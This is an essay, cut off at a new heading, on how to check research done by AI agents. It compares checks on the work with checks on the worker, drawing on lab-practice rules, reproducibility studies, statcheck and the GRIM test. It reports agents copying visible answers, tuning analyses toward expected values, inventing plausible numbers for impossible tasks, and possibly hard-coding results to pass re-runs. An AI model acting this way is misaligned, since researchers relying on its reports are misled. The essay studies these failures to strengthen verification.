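# Checking the Work or Checking the Worker: Quality Safeguards for Research Delegated to AI Agents

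## The two kinds of safeguard, and what each assumes

Readers, journals, employers and regulators use quality safeguards to decide whether to rely on a research result. These safeguards come in two kinds. An **artifact check** tests a research output (code, data, a number, a proof, a text), regardless of who produced it. A second analyst might recompute a table, or a referee might work through a proof line by line. A **producer check** acts on the producer (the person, organization or AI system that did the work) through training, credentials, supervision, reputation or penalties. A laboratory might hire only chemists with a chemistry degree, or a university might dismiss a professor who invented data.

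Most institutions combine the two kinds of safeguard without naming them, and with human researchers that does little harm. Nobody can repeat every experiment, so readers rely on what they know of the experimenter, and the experimenter knows that someone may one day ask for the data. Combining the safeguards becomes a problem for anyone who gives research to AI agents and must decide which results to accept, including in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI agent has no degree and no career to lose, so it is worth finding out how much of the ordinary confidence in research depends on credentials and careers.

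### Good Laboratory Practice

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a useful example because its rules set out both kinds of safeguard. They govern the safety studies, mostly on animals, cell cultures and chemicals, that companies submit to regulators to support a drug, a pesticide or a food additive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces them as Part 58 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The OECD, an organisation of 38 industrialised countries, has a parallel set, the OECD Principles of GLP. Part 58 excludes trials on people and exploratory work on whether a substance has any use.

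According to *Part I*, the background chapter of FDA's inspection programme, inspectors in the 1970s found safety studies that fell below an acceptable standard and whose data could not always show that a product was safe. FDA issued Part 58 on December 22, 1978, and it took effect the following June.

The best-known offender was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company in the Chicago area. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed its own GLP standards after learning of allegations that the company had given it falsified data. EPA had registered some pesticides based on that data, and many of the products then needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former company officials of mail fraud and false statements. Years later, a former assistant toxicologist at the company testified that a manager had made up rats' body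 weights for the intervals with no records. A lack of credentials does not explain this, since a professor of pathology and biochemistry had founded the company, and it employed biologists, chemists and physicians.

FDA later concluded that laboratories of this sort had been the exception. Its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), a proposal to lighten the rules, reviewed the 710 inspection reports the agency had evaluated from 1976 to the end of fiscal 1982. Of these, 72% showed few or no substantial deviations from the rules, 23% showed minor to significant deviations that the laboratory could correct voluntarily, and 4% showed major ones. FDA read the figures as a success for its programme, but they count departures from the rules rather than wrong results, and FDA had no comparable count from earlier years.

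The OECD published its Principles in 1981, attached to a decision that member countries would accept one another's safety data if the laboratory had followed the Principles and the OECD's test guidelines. A ministry can therefore rely on a foreign laboratory that its own staff have never visited. The US rules may still change. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2026) reported in August that the government's regulatory agenda includes a proposal to require a "modern quality system" under GLP.

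The table sorts the main duties in Part 58, following the text in FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987).

| Requirement | What it involves | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | A current summary of training, experience and job description for everyone who conducts or supervises a study | Producer check |
| Study director | One named scientist with overall responsibility for the conduct, interpretation and reporting of the study, who signs the final report | Producer check |
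| Disqualification | FDA's power to exclude the studies of a facility that broke the rules | Producer check |
| Written protocol | Objectives, methods and proposed statistics on paper, with a signed reason for every later change | Artifact check: gives the checker something to hold the report against |
| Raw data and specimens | An indexed archive from which others can reconstruct the study | Artifact check |
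| Reserve samples | Some of every batch of the test substance, for studies longer than four weeks | Artifact check |
| Data entries | A date and a signature or initials on each entry; corrections that leave the original legible and give a reason | Both |
| Quality assurance unit | Inspections while the study runs; comparison of the final report with the raw data | Both |

Disqualification has the widest reach of these. Before disqualifying a facility, FDA must find that it broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that milder measures such as a warning have not worked or probably would not. FDA may then presume that any study from the facility is unacceptable, including earlier ones, and require a company relying on a study to show that the violations did not affect it. A finding about the facility can therefore count against studies that nobody has examined.

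The study director must assure that staff accurately record and verify all experimental data. Some laboratories took this to mean that the director must personally witness every observation, but FDA said in 1984 that this was neither feasible nor necessary. The director therefore answers for thousands of observations made by other people. The director also answers for the interpretation of the results, and Part 58 requires no second check of that interpretation inside the laboratory. The quality assurance unit performs an artifact check, confirming that the reported results reflect the raw data, but it has no duty to ask whether the conclusion follows. For that, GLP relies on a qualified person's signature.

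Quality assurance combines both kinds of safeguard, because its inspections cover both individual studies and the laboratory that carries them out. The OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022) describes three types of inspection. Study-based inspections examine the work on a particular study. Facility-based inspections cover the installations and services that support all the studies, including staff training and computer systems. Process-based inspections cover a procedure repeated so often that inspecting it in every study would be impractical, and the OECD accepts that some studies may then have no inspection of their own during the experimental phase. Some national authorities do not allow this substitution. Their caution is understandable, since an inspector who has watched technicians dose some rats correctly can only infer that they dosed the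 others correctly too.

### Notebooks and logs

A laboratory notebook or log records how a result came about, and it can be used for either kind of check. Part 58 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022), still defines raw data by this use, as the worksheets, records and notes that are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report". *Questions and Answers*, FDA's guidance on the rules, applies the definition to the cards on animal cages. Cards with only the animal's number, the study number and the dates are not raw data, but once a technician writes an original observation on one, the laboratory must keep them all.

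A sheet of rat weights with a date and initials beside each entry can support both kinds of check. Averaging the weights and comparing the result with the report is an artifact check. Looking up the initials in the training file is a producer check, and so is noticing that one person is recorded as weighing animals in two buildings at the same hour. FDA instructs its inspectors to do both. They review training summaries and the study director's actual involvement, and they compare analytical raw data with the reported results.

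Software has made the record longer and harder to read. In an answer posted on August 10, 2026, about laboratories that keep raw data in databases, the OECD wrote that a laboratory must be able to show that every step of data processing can be fully reconstructed. This requires provenance, the record of which run, data set and setting produced a given number. A log that the surrounding software captures automatically is evidence about what a program did, while an account that a researcher or a model writes afterwards needs to be checked itself.

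### Re-execution, reproducibility and replication

Many artifact checks repeat some or all of the work, and the names for these repetitions are easy to confuse. Suppose a team wants to know whether an extra round of training makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests more often. The team gives the chatbot the same 200 dangerous requests before and after the training, saves the answers, and uses a script to count the refusals. There are 150 refusals before and 170 after, so the team reports refusal rates of 75% and 85%.

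**Re-execution** is running the original code on the original data again. Here that means running the script on the saved answers, which takes seconds. A result has **computational reproducibility** if the same data and the same analysis give the reported numbers again. Re-execution is one way to test this, and writing a new script from the report's description of the method is another. If the report's author had mistakenly copied a figure of 87% from an earlier run, either test would have exposed the error. **Replication** is testing the same claim with new data, such as 200 new requests and a new training run.

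Suppose the script counts every answer containing the word "cannot" as a refusal, and 20 of the later answers say that the user cannot buy the substance in a shop and then explain how to make it. The true count is 150, and the extra training did nothing. Re-execution still returns 170, so the result is reproducible. A replication will probably show the same false improvement if the team scores the new answers with the old script. To find the mistake, someone has to read some of the answers or count refusals by a different method.

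Replication is slow in toxicology, as the pesticide makers discovered after Industrial Bio-Test. The GLP archive is a cheaper substitute that lets a regulator retrace the study without a second set of animals, but it cannot show whether a second set would have reacted the same way.

### What a producer check takes for granted

Someone who accepts a result because of who produced it relies on four assumptions:

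1. Competence that the producer showed on one task carries over to the next.
2. The producer stays the same between the check and the work.
3. The producer minds penalties.
4. Someone can ask the producer to explain its work, and the answer is informative.

The training record relies most on competence carrying over from one task to another. It lists what a person has learned and done, and the laboratory infers that the person can do the job at hand. This is a reasonable inference for people, because human skills tend to occur in familiar combinations. A statistician who can fit a survival model can almost certainly read a spreadsheet without mixing up the columns, so examiners don't test for it. The inference is weaker for any producer whose abilities are combined differently.

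Process-based inspection depends on the people and procedures inspected staying the same. Part 58 hardly mentions this assumption, since people change slowly, but it does cover the points at which change happens. The training summary must be current, management must promptly replace a study director when necessary, and the laboratory must keep a dated history of its procedures.

Penalties work on a producer that expects to be around later and cares what happens to it then. A disqualified laboratory's studies can no longer be used in applications to FDA, so a company that sells safety studies loses most of its value. Industrial Bio-Test is evidence that deterrence can fail even with people who have a great deal to lose. A penalty also deters only if somebody stands a fair chance of finding the fault, which usually takes an artifact check.

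GLP builds in explanation at many points. The final report must name the study director, the other scientists and the supervisors, every correction to a data entry must include a reason, and FDA's inspectors interview the staff who use computer systems and watch them at work. All of this assumes a person who remembers what happened and whose account is tied to it. A technician who swapped two cages may lie about it, but still has a memory of the cages that questioning could bring out.

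### What an artifact check takes for granted

Someone who accepts a result because it survived a check also relies on four assumptions:

1. The output contains the evidence needed to test it.
2. A standard of correctness exists.
3. The checker does not share the producer's errors.
4. The errors were not selected for passing the check.

Checking the final report's arithmetic would not have exposed the invented rat weights, because they looked like any other numbers in the tables. The evidence that they were invented was the lack of weighing records. A checker therefore needs the raw data as well as the report, but GLP lets a laboratory discard its raw data as soon as two years after FDA approves the product. Once the data are gone, the reader has to rely on a signature again.

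A table of weights is correct if its figures match the sheets. Competent pathologists may disagree, however, about whether three liver lesions in the high-dose group were caused by the drug or due to chance, and recomputing every number in the report will not settle the question.

GLP requires the quality assurance unit to be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people on the study, though FDA allowed in 1984 that someone who works on one study may inspect another. The OECD rules out any hierarchical link, in either direction, between an independent inspector and the people inspected. These rules protect the inspector from pressure, but they don't help when the inspector and the study director learned the same wrong formula from the same textbook. Mistakes that producers and checkers tend to make together are called correlated errors, and they make a second check less useful. Suppose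 each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% do, and the second checker adds confidence without catching any more errors.

The assumption about selection is the least familiar of the four. In an invented example, 20% of a producer's results are wrong, and a check passes every correct result and catches 90% of the wrong ones. The wrong results that pass are 2% of the total and the correct ones are 80%, so about 2.4% of accepted results are wrong. Now suppose the producer can see the verdict and try again, up to five attempts in all, and each new attempt at a wrong result changes its details without correcting it. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Roughly 9.3% of accepted results are then wrong, nearly four times as many, although the check is unchanged. This can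 happen without bad intent if the producer simply keeps revising until the result passes.

Producer checks limit this effect among human researchers. Someone who reworks the numbers until the quality assurance unit is satisfied knows that this is fraud, that it takes effort, and that people have been convicted of it. Most errors that reach a checker are therefore accidents, and a test that catches nine in ten of them is worth having. Artifact checks have a good record in human science partly because of the producers, so that record may not carry over to a producer that penalties don't deter.

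### When the producer is a research agent

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs research steps itself, such as writing code, running experiments and drafting the report. Here the producer is the model version plus its tools and instructions, because changing any of them can change the work.

Such agents already do part of the work in AI laboratories. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a post the same month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those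 ratings, so the figure itself depends on work delegated to AI.

Part 58 treats whatever does the work in a laboratory as either personnel or equipment. Personnel have training records and are accountable for what they sign. Equipment has calibration logs, and FDA inspectors look for a validation study for each computer system. A research agent fits neither category well. It chooses methods and drafts conclusions, which are a study director's responsibilities, but it is also software that a laboratory can copy, test on a thousand tasks and replace overnight. Much of its work is also exploratory, which GLP doesn't cover, so there may be no protocol to check the report against. Drug regulators have begun to face this problem, in draft European rules on AI in drug manufacturing and in a 2026 FDA warning letter.

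Producer checks are still useful when the producer is an AI agent, and artifact checks are not enough by themselves. A fixed model version stays the same from day to day, as no technician does, provided that the supplier has not changed it under the same name. Penalties seem useless against the model itself, but they still work on the company that sells it and the person who signs the report. Logs that can capture every command make artifact checks stronger, but these checks may become much weaker if the checker is a copy of the producer, or if the agent can run the check as often as it likes before handing in the work. A person with a folder of agent-written results has to ask whether each of the eight assumptions still holds when the producer is an agent.

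## Re-running the analysis

Someone checking agent-written results should begin by running the code again. If the code does not run, or its numbers differ from those in the report, there is little point in studying the argument built on them. Re-running the code is also quick when automated. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, automated it for political science papers, and a paper with usable files typically took under ten minutes. Before such automation, the work was slow enough that few people did it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), who automate the same job in *PaperRepro*, mention an effort in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers.

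### From frozen files to a verdict

The checker first copies the code, the data and a description of the computing environment (software versions, settings, random seeds) into a folder that nobody edits afterwards. The checker also records a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that anyone can later confirm the files are the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, a benchmark built on 16 psychology papers, starts this way. A private copy also guards against files disappearing. When Xu and Yang returned to 67 papers from an earlier project, the public archives for 12 were gone. An agent's working folder can change faster than a journal archive, because the agent may still be editing it.

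Next, the checker removes the reported results from whatever the re-runner, a person or another agent, will see, because an agent that can see the answer may return it without doing the analysis. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) let agents see the results in early versions of their system, and the agents often copied them. In the final version, the researchers blanked every value in the results tables and had the agent fill them in. They also checked the finished scripts for results typed in as constants.

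A paper's title and author names can also reveal the answer to an agent. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 28 social science packages from an existing benchmark. Both agents got every task right when titles and authors were visible. When these were removed, Claude Code got 88.9% right and Codex 76.5%.

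Someone then runs a copy of the code from beginning to end. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual obstacles: scripts that must run in an undocumented order, file paths that exist only on the author's computer, and figures that a script displays but doesn't save. Whoever re-runs the code has to make some repairs, so the checker needs a rule about which ones are acceptable. In the psychology benchmark, agents that had the original code were allowed to change file paths, how output was captured, and the environment. An automatic comparison of the old and new code flagged anything more substantial.

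The benchmark also had a single-pass rule, which barred the agent from adjusting filters, models or rounding to get closer to the expected values once a run had produced a complete set of numbers. Without this rule, the re-runner can keep trying until something matches, which weakens the check just as repeated attempts by the producer do. The rule needs enforcing, since an audit of the agents' actions classed only 90 of the 140 runs as clean.

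The comparison needs a tolerance, set before anyone sees the new numbers. Xu and Yang rounded each computed coefficient to the number of decimals in the paper and then required exact equality. If a paper reports 0.18, a computed 0.1849 passes and 0.1851 fails. A 1% tolerance would reject both, since even 0.1849 is 2.7% away from 0.18, although the author may only have rounded the result.

The choice of tolerance can change how a whole system is judged. In the psychology benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reproduced 73.3% of its targets (groups of values reported together) under a rule that accepted correct rounding, and 57.4% under a strict tolerance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 69.9% under both, so which model came first depended on the tolerance. When code trains a model, results also vary with the random seed and sometimes with the hardware, so it is better to run several seeds and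 check whether the reported value falls within the spread of results.

Finally, the checker finds out why each mismatch occurred. The psychology benchmark registered four causes in advance: errors in preparing the data, defining a variable, choosing the statistical model and doing the computation. A fifth turned up during the work, when the original software was unavailable and the agent's substitute behaved differently. Missing materials and mistakes in the re-run need categories too.

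Many mismatches are harmless. In Xu and Yang's demonstration case, a study of vote buying in Colombia, the author's code reproduced 31 of 35 reported coefficients. All four misses came from one survey file that access restrictions kept out of the public package. Most of the largest discrepancies that Kohler and colleagues checked informally were differences in units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data. An unexplained mismatch is more worrying, and a reader has good reason not to accept the result until someone finds the cause.

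### Re-execution, rebuilding and scaled-down runs

Re-running the original code exposes missing files, numbers left over from an older version, and results that somebody edited by hand. It does not catch mistakes in the method, like the miscounted refusals. Rewriting the analysis from its written description, without looking at the old code, can reveal that the code did not do what the report describes.

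Rebuilding an analysis is harder because written descriptions leave so much out. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Competent analysts also make different choices when a description leaves out details. In an earlier project, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the same task in repeated independent runs. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code varied them more, but the conclusions stayed broadly in line with the human ones. A rebuilt estimate that differs somewhat from the original is therefore weak evidence of an error, though a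 change of sign needs an explanation.

Some work, such as training a large model for several weeks, costs too much to repeat in full. For such work, Liu and colleagues propose that researchers publish an Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), a structured folder of claims, code, failed attempts and raw outputs. They also describe a certificate for it called the ARA Seal. The first level is an automatic check of the folder's structure. At the second, an agent grades the argument without running anything. The third is the execution level.

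At the execution level, a verifying agent tests the paper's central claims, such as those in the list of contributions and those on which most other claims depend, using small data, short training and toy settings. The agent receives the core code and a description of the method but never the reported numbers. It records whether the direction of each claim holds, for example whether method A beats method B. The journal or conference sets a computing budget, and any claim whose check would exceed it is labeled "unverified", with an estimate of the computing the check would need.

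The label is useful because it keeps readers from mistaking a partial check for a complete one. But small-scale tests can mislead about full-scale results. A method that helps only after long training will fail a short test, and one that learns quickly and then stalls will pass. Liu and colleagues treat full-scale reproduction as optional and expect it mostly after a paper is accepted, which is little help to someone who has to act on the result now.

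A reader can often avoid part of the problem by splitting the work. If the agent saved the trained model's answers, the reader can rerun the scoring and statistics in full, and only the training has to be repeated at a smaller scale. Re-execution makes sense for every result whose files exist, while rebuilding makes sense for the few numbers that a decision depends on.

### What re-running finds in human work

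Xu and Yang sampled 384 of the 3,464 quantitative papers that three leading political science journals published between 2010 and 2025, taking eight from each journal in each year. A language model, Claude, directed the work and handled failures, while fixed program code did the estimation and matching. A paper counted as fully reproducible if the re-run matched every coefficient in the regression tables of its main text.

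In 2015 and 2016 the journals began requiring authors to deposit their data and code, under an initiative called Data Access and Research Transparency. At various dates they also started running the code before publication. After weighting the sample to represent all 3,464 papers, Xu and Yang estimated that 29.6% of papers were fully reproducible before the change and 79.8% after it. Of the 147 sampled papers that were not fully reproducible, 109 had no replication package and 24 depended on restricted data. Of the 251 papers with accessible materials, 237 (94.4%) were fully reproducible.

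So the improvement came mostly from authors posting files that earlier authors had not shared. Xu and Yang particularly credit journals that run the code. The *American Journal of Political Science*, which hired an outside institute to do this in 2015, has the highest rate after the change, at 84.4%. But the *Journal of Politics* reached 81.2% even though it ran authors' code for only part of the period, starting in about 2021. This before-and-after comparison of three journals cannot cleanly separate the effect of running the code from the effect of requiring authors to deposit it.

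The 94.4% also needs qualifying. Journals had already checked many of these packages before publication, which nobody has done for an agent's folder. The workflow repaired coding errors in 10 studies and counted them as reproduced. Counting those as failures lowers the figure to 227 of 251, or 90.4%. The comparison covered only point estimates, not standard errors, figures or descriptive tables. It also checked each reported coefficient against every coefficient the code produced, so a reported 0.02 could match an unrelated estimate that rounded to 0.02.

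With those reservations, human authors' code nearly always reproduces their reported numbers when it is available. This is good evidence that they kept careful records, but little evidence that they chose the right analysis.

Running the code can still lead someone to notice a problem in the analysis. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, an agent told only to reproduce 111 computational physics papers raised substantive concerns about the methods of roughly 42% of them, and 97.7% of these concerns emerged only after it had run the calculations. The concerns are not yet confirmed errors, so the 42% is not an estimate of how many papers are wrong. An automatic comparison of coefficients would have missed all of them, which suggests asking whoever re-runs the code, person or agent, to record anything odd as well as whether the results match.

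### How well agents do the re-running

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest had ChatGPT lead the work with minimal human oversight. Each team tried to reproduce published social science results, looked for coding errors and proposed robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with other reasonable choices.

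The human-only teams reproduced 94% of the results, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams. In the working-paper version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, the AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than the AI-led teams.

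For people who work alongside an agent, the most relevant finding is that teams assisted by ChatGPT reproduced about as many results as human-only teams but missed more of the serious mistakes. Perhaps people who have an assistant to run the code read less of it themselves.

Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound, and purpose-built coding agents have since done much better. Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the anonymised materials of 54 social science papers, divided into 221 tasks such as extracting a coefficient. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Much of the gap arose because Codex could not get some of the code running.

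These rates are not comparable with the 37%, because Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that had come out identically in three manual runs, except for 10 tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. They ran each agent three times on every task under three conditions. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent correctly reported that an impossible task could not be done.

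| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, the paper and a confirmatory instruction | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The confirmatory instruction told the agent to explore defensible alternative analyses and select the results closest to those in the paper. In the failed attempts, the agents filled in plausible numbers, drawing on values in the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the instruction for both agents' decline, but Claude Code had already declined once it could read the paper. With 30 attempts per condition, the difference between 63.3% and 70.0% is two attempts. Codex's correct answers fell from 27 to 18 when the instruction was added, so the wording probably did matter for Codex.

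The instruction looks harmless or even useful when judged only by the overall score. Codex's score across all 221 tasks rose from 65.4% with the paper alone to 74.1% with the paper and the instruction, largely because Codex gave up less often. A manager who tuned the prompt for the highest reproduction rate would have chosen the version most likely to make the agent hide missing data. Mixing a few deliberately impossible tasks in with the real ones would expose this problem with little extra work.

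Agents do worse when they have to rebuild the analysis. In the psychology benchmark, GPT-5.5 reproduced 39.5% of targets without the original code and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 41.3%. With the code, each reproduced roughly 70%. These figures are provisional because the published values were visible in the manuscripts and each combination was tried only once.

Kohler and colleagues studied rebuilding in more depth, withholding both the code and the results. They tested seven combinations of four models and different agent software on 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already found fully reproducible. Depending on the combination, 78% to 91% of rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the original, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". With the best combination, GPT-5.4 in the open-source tool OpenCode, over 80% of rebuilt coefficients fell within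 the original's 95% confidence interval. These rates exclude the coefficients that an agent failed to produce, about 18% on average.

Kohler and colleagues had another agent trace each discrepancy to its source. The largest group came from papers that described their code incompletely or wrongly. One paper left out which number in the data stood for the Democratic party, so one agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. Because an agent did the tracing and an automated auditor checked it, the exact share of discrepancies from each source deserves less trust than the examples. Still, a failed rebuild often comes from a fault in the paper's description, and a checker can ask a research agent for the missing detail before deciding that the result is wrong.

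In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had Codex with GPT-5.4 try to replicate four papers on training models to solve or discover physical equations. The agent worked on each paper three times without the original code, and each run took between 1.2 and 13 hours. Their software made the agent list the paper's claims, write down a rule for accepting each one before judging the output, and link every output to a recorded run. By those rules, the agent matched all 158 claims it had listed.

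Hans and Bilionis then checked 39 of the numerical results against limits they had set from the accuracy reported in the original papers, and 37 passed. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and 16.4% against a limit of 10%. The 10% limit was partly a matter of convention, but the 1% limit was the source paper's own scale. The agent's acceptance rule had let both results through. The agent was also inconsistent about what kind of evidence a claim needed. It chose the same type of rule in all three runs for 19 of 20 claims from one paper, but for only 5 of 11 from another. Two missed limits out of 39 is a good record, but whoever will rely on the work should set the tolerances instead of leaving them to the agent.

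### Whether it matters who wrote the code

People usually defend re-execution as a safeguard on AI work by arguing that a computer runs code the same way whoever wrote it. A check that worked for human authors should then work equally well for agents, without anyone having to judge the author's training or honesty. Xu and Yang's matching step would indeed treat a professor's script and an agent's script alike.

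How much a reader learns when a result passes re-execution depends on which mistakes its author tends to make. In an invented example, a human team produces 100 results, of which 20 are wrong. Ten of the errors are record-keeping slips that re-execution exposes, and ten are mistakes in the analysis that it misses. The reader accepts the 90 results that pass, and 10 of them (11%) are wrong. An agent also gets 20 of 100 results wrong, but it rarely miscopies a number, so only two of its errors are slips and 18 are mistakes in the analysis. The reader accepts 98 of the agent's results, and 18 of them (18%) are wrong, so a pass is weaker evidence that the agent's result is correct.

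A package that runs used to be weak evidence of care as well, because tidying the files took a person days. An agent can tidy them in minutes whether or not the analysis is sound. It can also write a script that passes every re-run by printing stored numbers, which is why Kohler and colleagues looked for constants in the code.

Repeated runs by the same agent also differ. When Kohler and colleagues had two agents rebuild 20 papers three times each, the overall grades for the tables were mostly stable, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. Re-executing the script from one run would reproduce that run's numbers and hide this variation. It is therefore worth also having the agent redo the analysis from scratch a few times, though this would be unreasonable to ask of most colleagues.

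### A bug that reproduces perfectly

Suppose a safety team asks an agent to build a filter that flags dangerous requests to a chatbot. The filter has to beat an existing keyword list, which classifies 75% of requests correctly. The data set contains 1,000 labelled requests, made up of 500 originals and one reworded copy of each. The agent shuffles all 1,000, trains the filter on 800 and tests it on the other 200. It fixes the random seed, saves everything and reports that the filter is 94% accurate.

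For any request in the test set, the chance that its twin landed in the training set is 800 in 999, or about 80%. So for roughly 160 of the 200 test requests, the training set contains a near-copy with the correct label. If the filter gets all 160 right, along with 28 of the remaining 40, it scores 188 out of 200, which is the reported 94%. It would then be right on only 70% of the requests without a twin in the training set, which is worse than the keyword list it was supposed to replace.

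Re-running the code gives 188 out of 200. A new random seed changes little, because about 80% of the test requests will still have a twin in the training set. An analyst who rebuilds the work from the report will repeat the mistake, because the report describes a "random 80/20 split".

A scaled-down run on 100 randomly chosen requests would break up most of the pairs, and the score would drop to about 72% even if the filter learned just as well from less data. But the checker could easily attribute the drop to the smaller scale, because a filter is expected to do worse with less training and, with only 20 test requests, the margin of error is about 20 points either way.

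Someone who knows how the data set was built will find the error by reading the few lines of code that make the split. A search for near-duplicates across the two sets or a replication on newly collected requests will also reveal it. Keeping each pair on one side of the split corrects the error.

### What a pass allows the reader to claim

A clean re-execution shows that the code, run on the same data in the same environment, gives the reported numbers to the stated precision. The reader then need not worry that the headline figures came from another version of the code, though tracing each number in a long report to the run that produced it is a separate task. A rebuild from the written method that gives matching results also shows that the method is complete enough for someone else to follow. A scaled-down run can show only that the effect points the same way at small scale.

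None of these shows that the conclusion is true. For example, Xu and Yang's other study examined 215 published estimates from 92 papers that used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate a causal effect by using an outside source of variation. Where the materials were available, the workflow reproduced the benchmark estimates exactly. It then ran standard diagnostic tests on them. The estimates were typically three times as large as those from ordinary regression, and in the observational studies the gap was wider where the outside source of variation was weaker. Xu and Yang take this as a sign that many of the estimates rest on fragile assumptions. They could run these tests at this scale only because the code and data worked, which is a good reason to insist on re-execution even when it finds nothing wrong.

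A pass also applies only to the files that the checker froze. If the agent later corrects even one line, the hash changes and the checker has to run the analysis again, which usually takes a few minutes.

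## Checking the report against the files behind it

A clean re-run confirms that the code produces certain numbers, but the report may still attribute one of them to the wrong experiment. An agent's project can contain dozens of runs with similar results, so someone has to compare the report with the files. Tools for checking reported numbers have existed for about a decade. They come from psychology, where the checker usually had only the published article.

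### Consistency checks built for human papers

A consistency check automatically tests whether reported numbers can all be true together. A psychologist who compares two groups usually reports a test statistic (the size of the difference relative to the noise in the data), the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ). By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant. The test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so one consistency check, a program called statcheck, can recompute it.

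In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) explain how Statcheck works. It converts an article to plain text and searches for results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". It then recomputes the p-value and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. A test statistic of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which contradicts the printed "p < .05". But the printed 2.0 could be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, which would give a p-value between .0498 and .0613. Part of that range is below .05, so Statcheck accepts the result.

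Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles and extracted 258,105 p-values, of which 9.7% did not match their own test statistics. Among the articles with readable results, 49.6% contained at least one such inconsistency, and 12.9% contained a gross one, where the printed and recomputed values fell on opposite sides of .05. Gross inconsistencies were more common in results reported as significant (1.56%) than in the rest (0.97%). The data could not show whether this was because authors round in their own favour, because they check welcome results less carefully, or because journals prefer papers whose errors make results significant.

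Statcheck also misses results and raises false alarms. In 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, it read 67.5% of the results and missed most of those in tables. It flagged 7.2% of the p-values it read, compared with 4.3% in the hand check, mainly because it counts "p = .000" as an error and does not recognise corrections for running many tests at once.

PsychOpen, a publisher of psychology journals, has run statcheck on every accepted article since the beginning of 2017 and asks authors to correct what it finds. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two journals that adopted the tool with two similar journals that did not, using more than 7,000 articles from before and after. Inconsistencies of both kinds fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck. The journals chose whether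 to adopt it, so other differences between them may explain part of the result, and Nuijten and Wicherts call the support preliminary. An author can also clear a flag by changing whichever number is easiest to change, so wrong results may not have fallen as fast as inconsistent ones.

The GRIM test needs only a mean and a sample size. In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) invent a study in which 28 people rate a statement from 1 to 7 and the reported mean is 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must also be a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 to 5.21, so no set of answers has a mean of 5.19.

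The test weakens as samples grow. With 75 people, 75 of the 100 pairs of decimal digits can occur, so a mistyped mean has a 75% chance of passing. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles, could test 71 of them, and found at least one impossible mean in 36 of those 71. They asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases and received it for nine, all of which contained reporting errors. Some authors had excluded participants from the analysis but not from the stated sample size, one had written a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells, and others had copied figures wrongly from their software. Brown and Heathers had also misread one of these articles, mistaking an average over several questions for a single answer.

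GRIM works on percentages too. A refusal rate measured on 200 requests must be a multiple of 0.5%, so a reported rate of 84.7% would be impossible. But if the report averages five such runs, any percentage with one decimal place is possible and the test can't detect errors. GRIM is also hard to automate. In a bachelor's thesis, Pleunes used AI to extract the inputs from articles, which worked well enough for statcheck but poorly for GRIM, because the mean, the sample size and the type of data often appear in different parts of the text.

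### Why an agent's wrong number can pass

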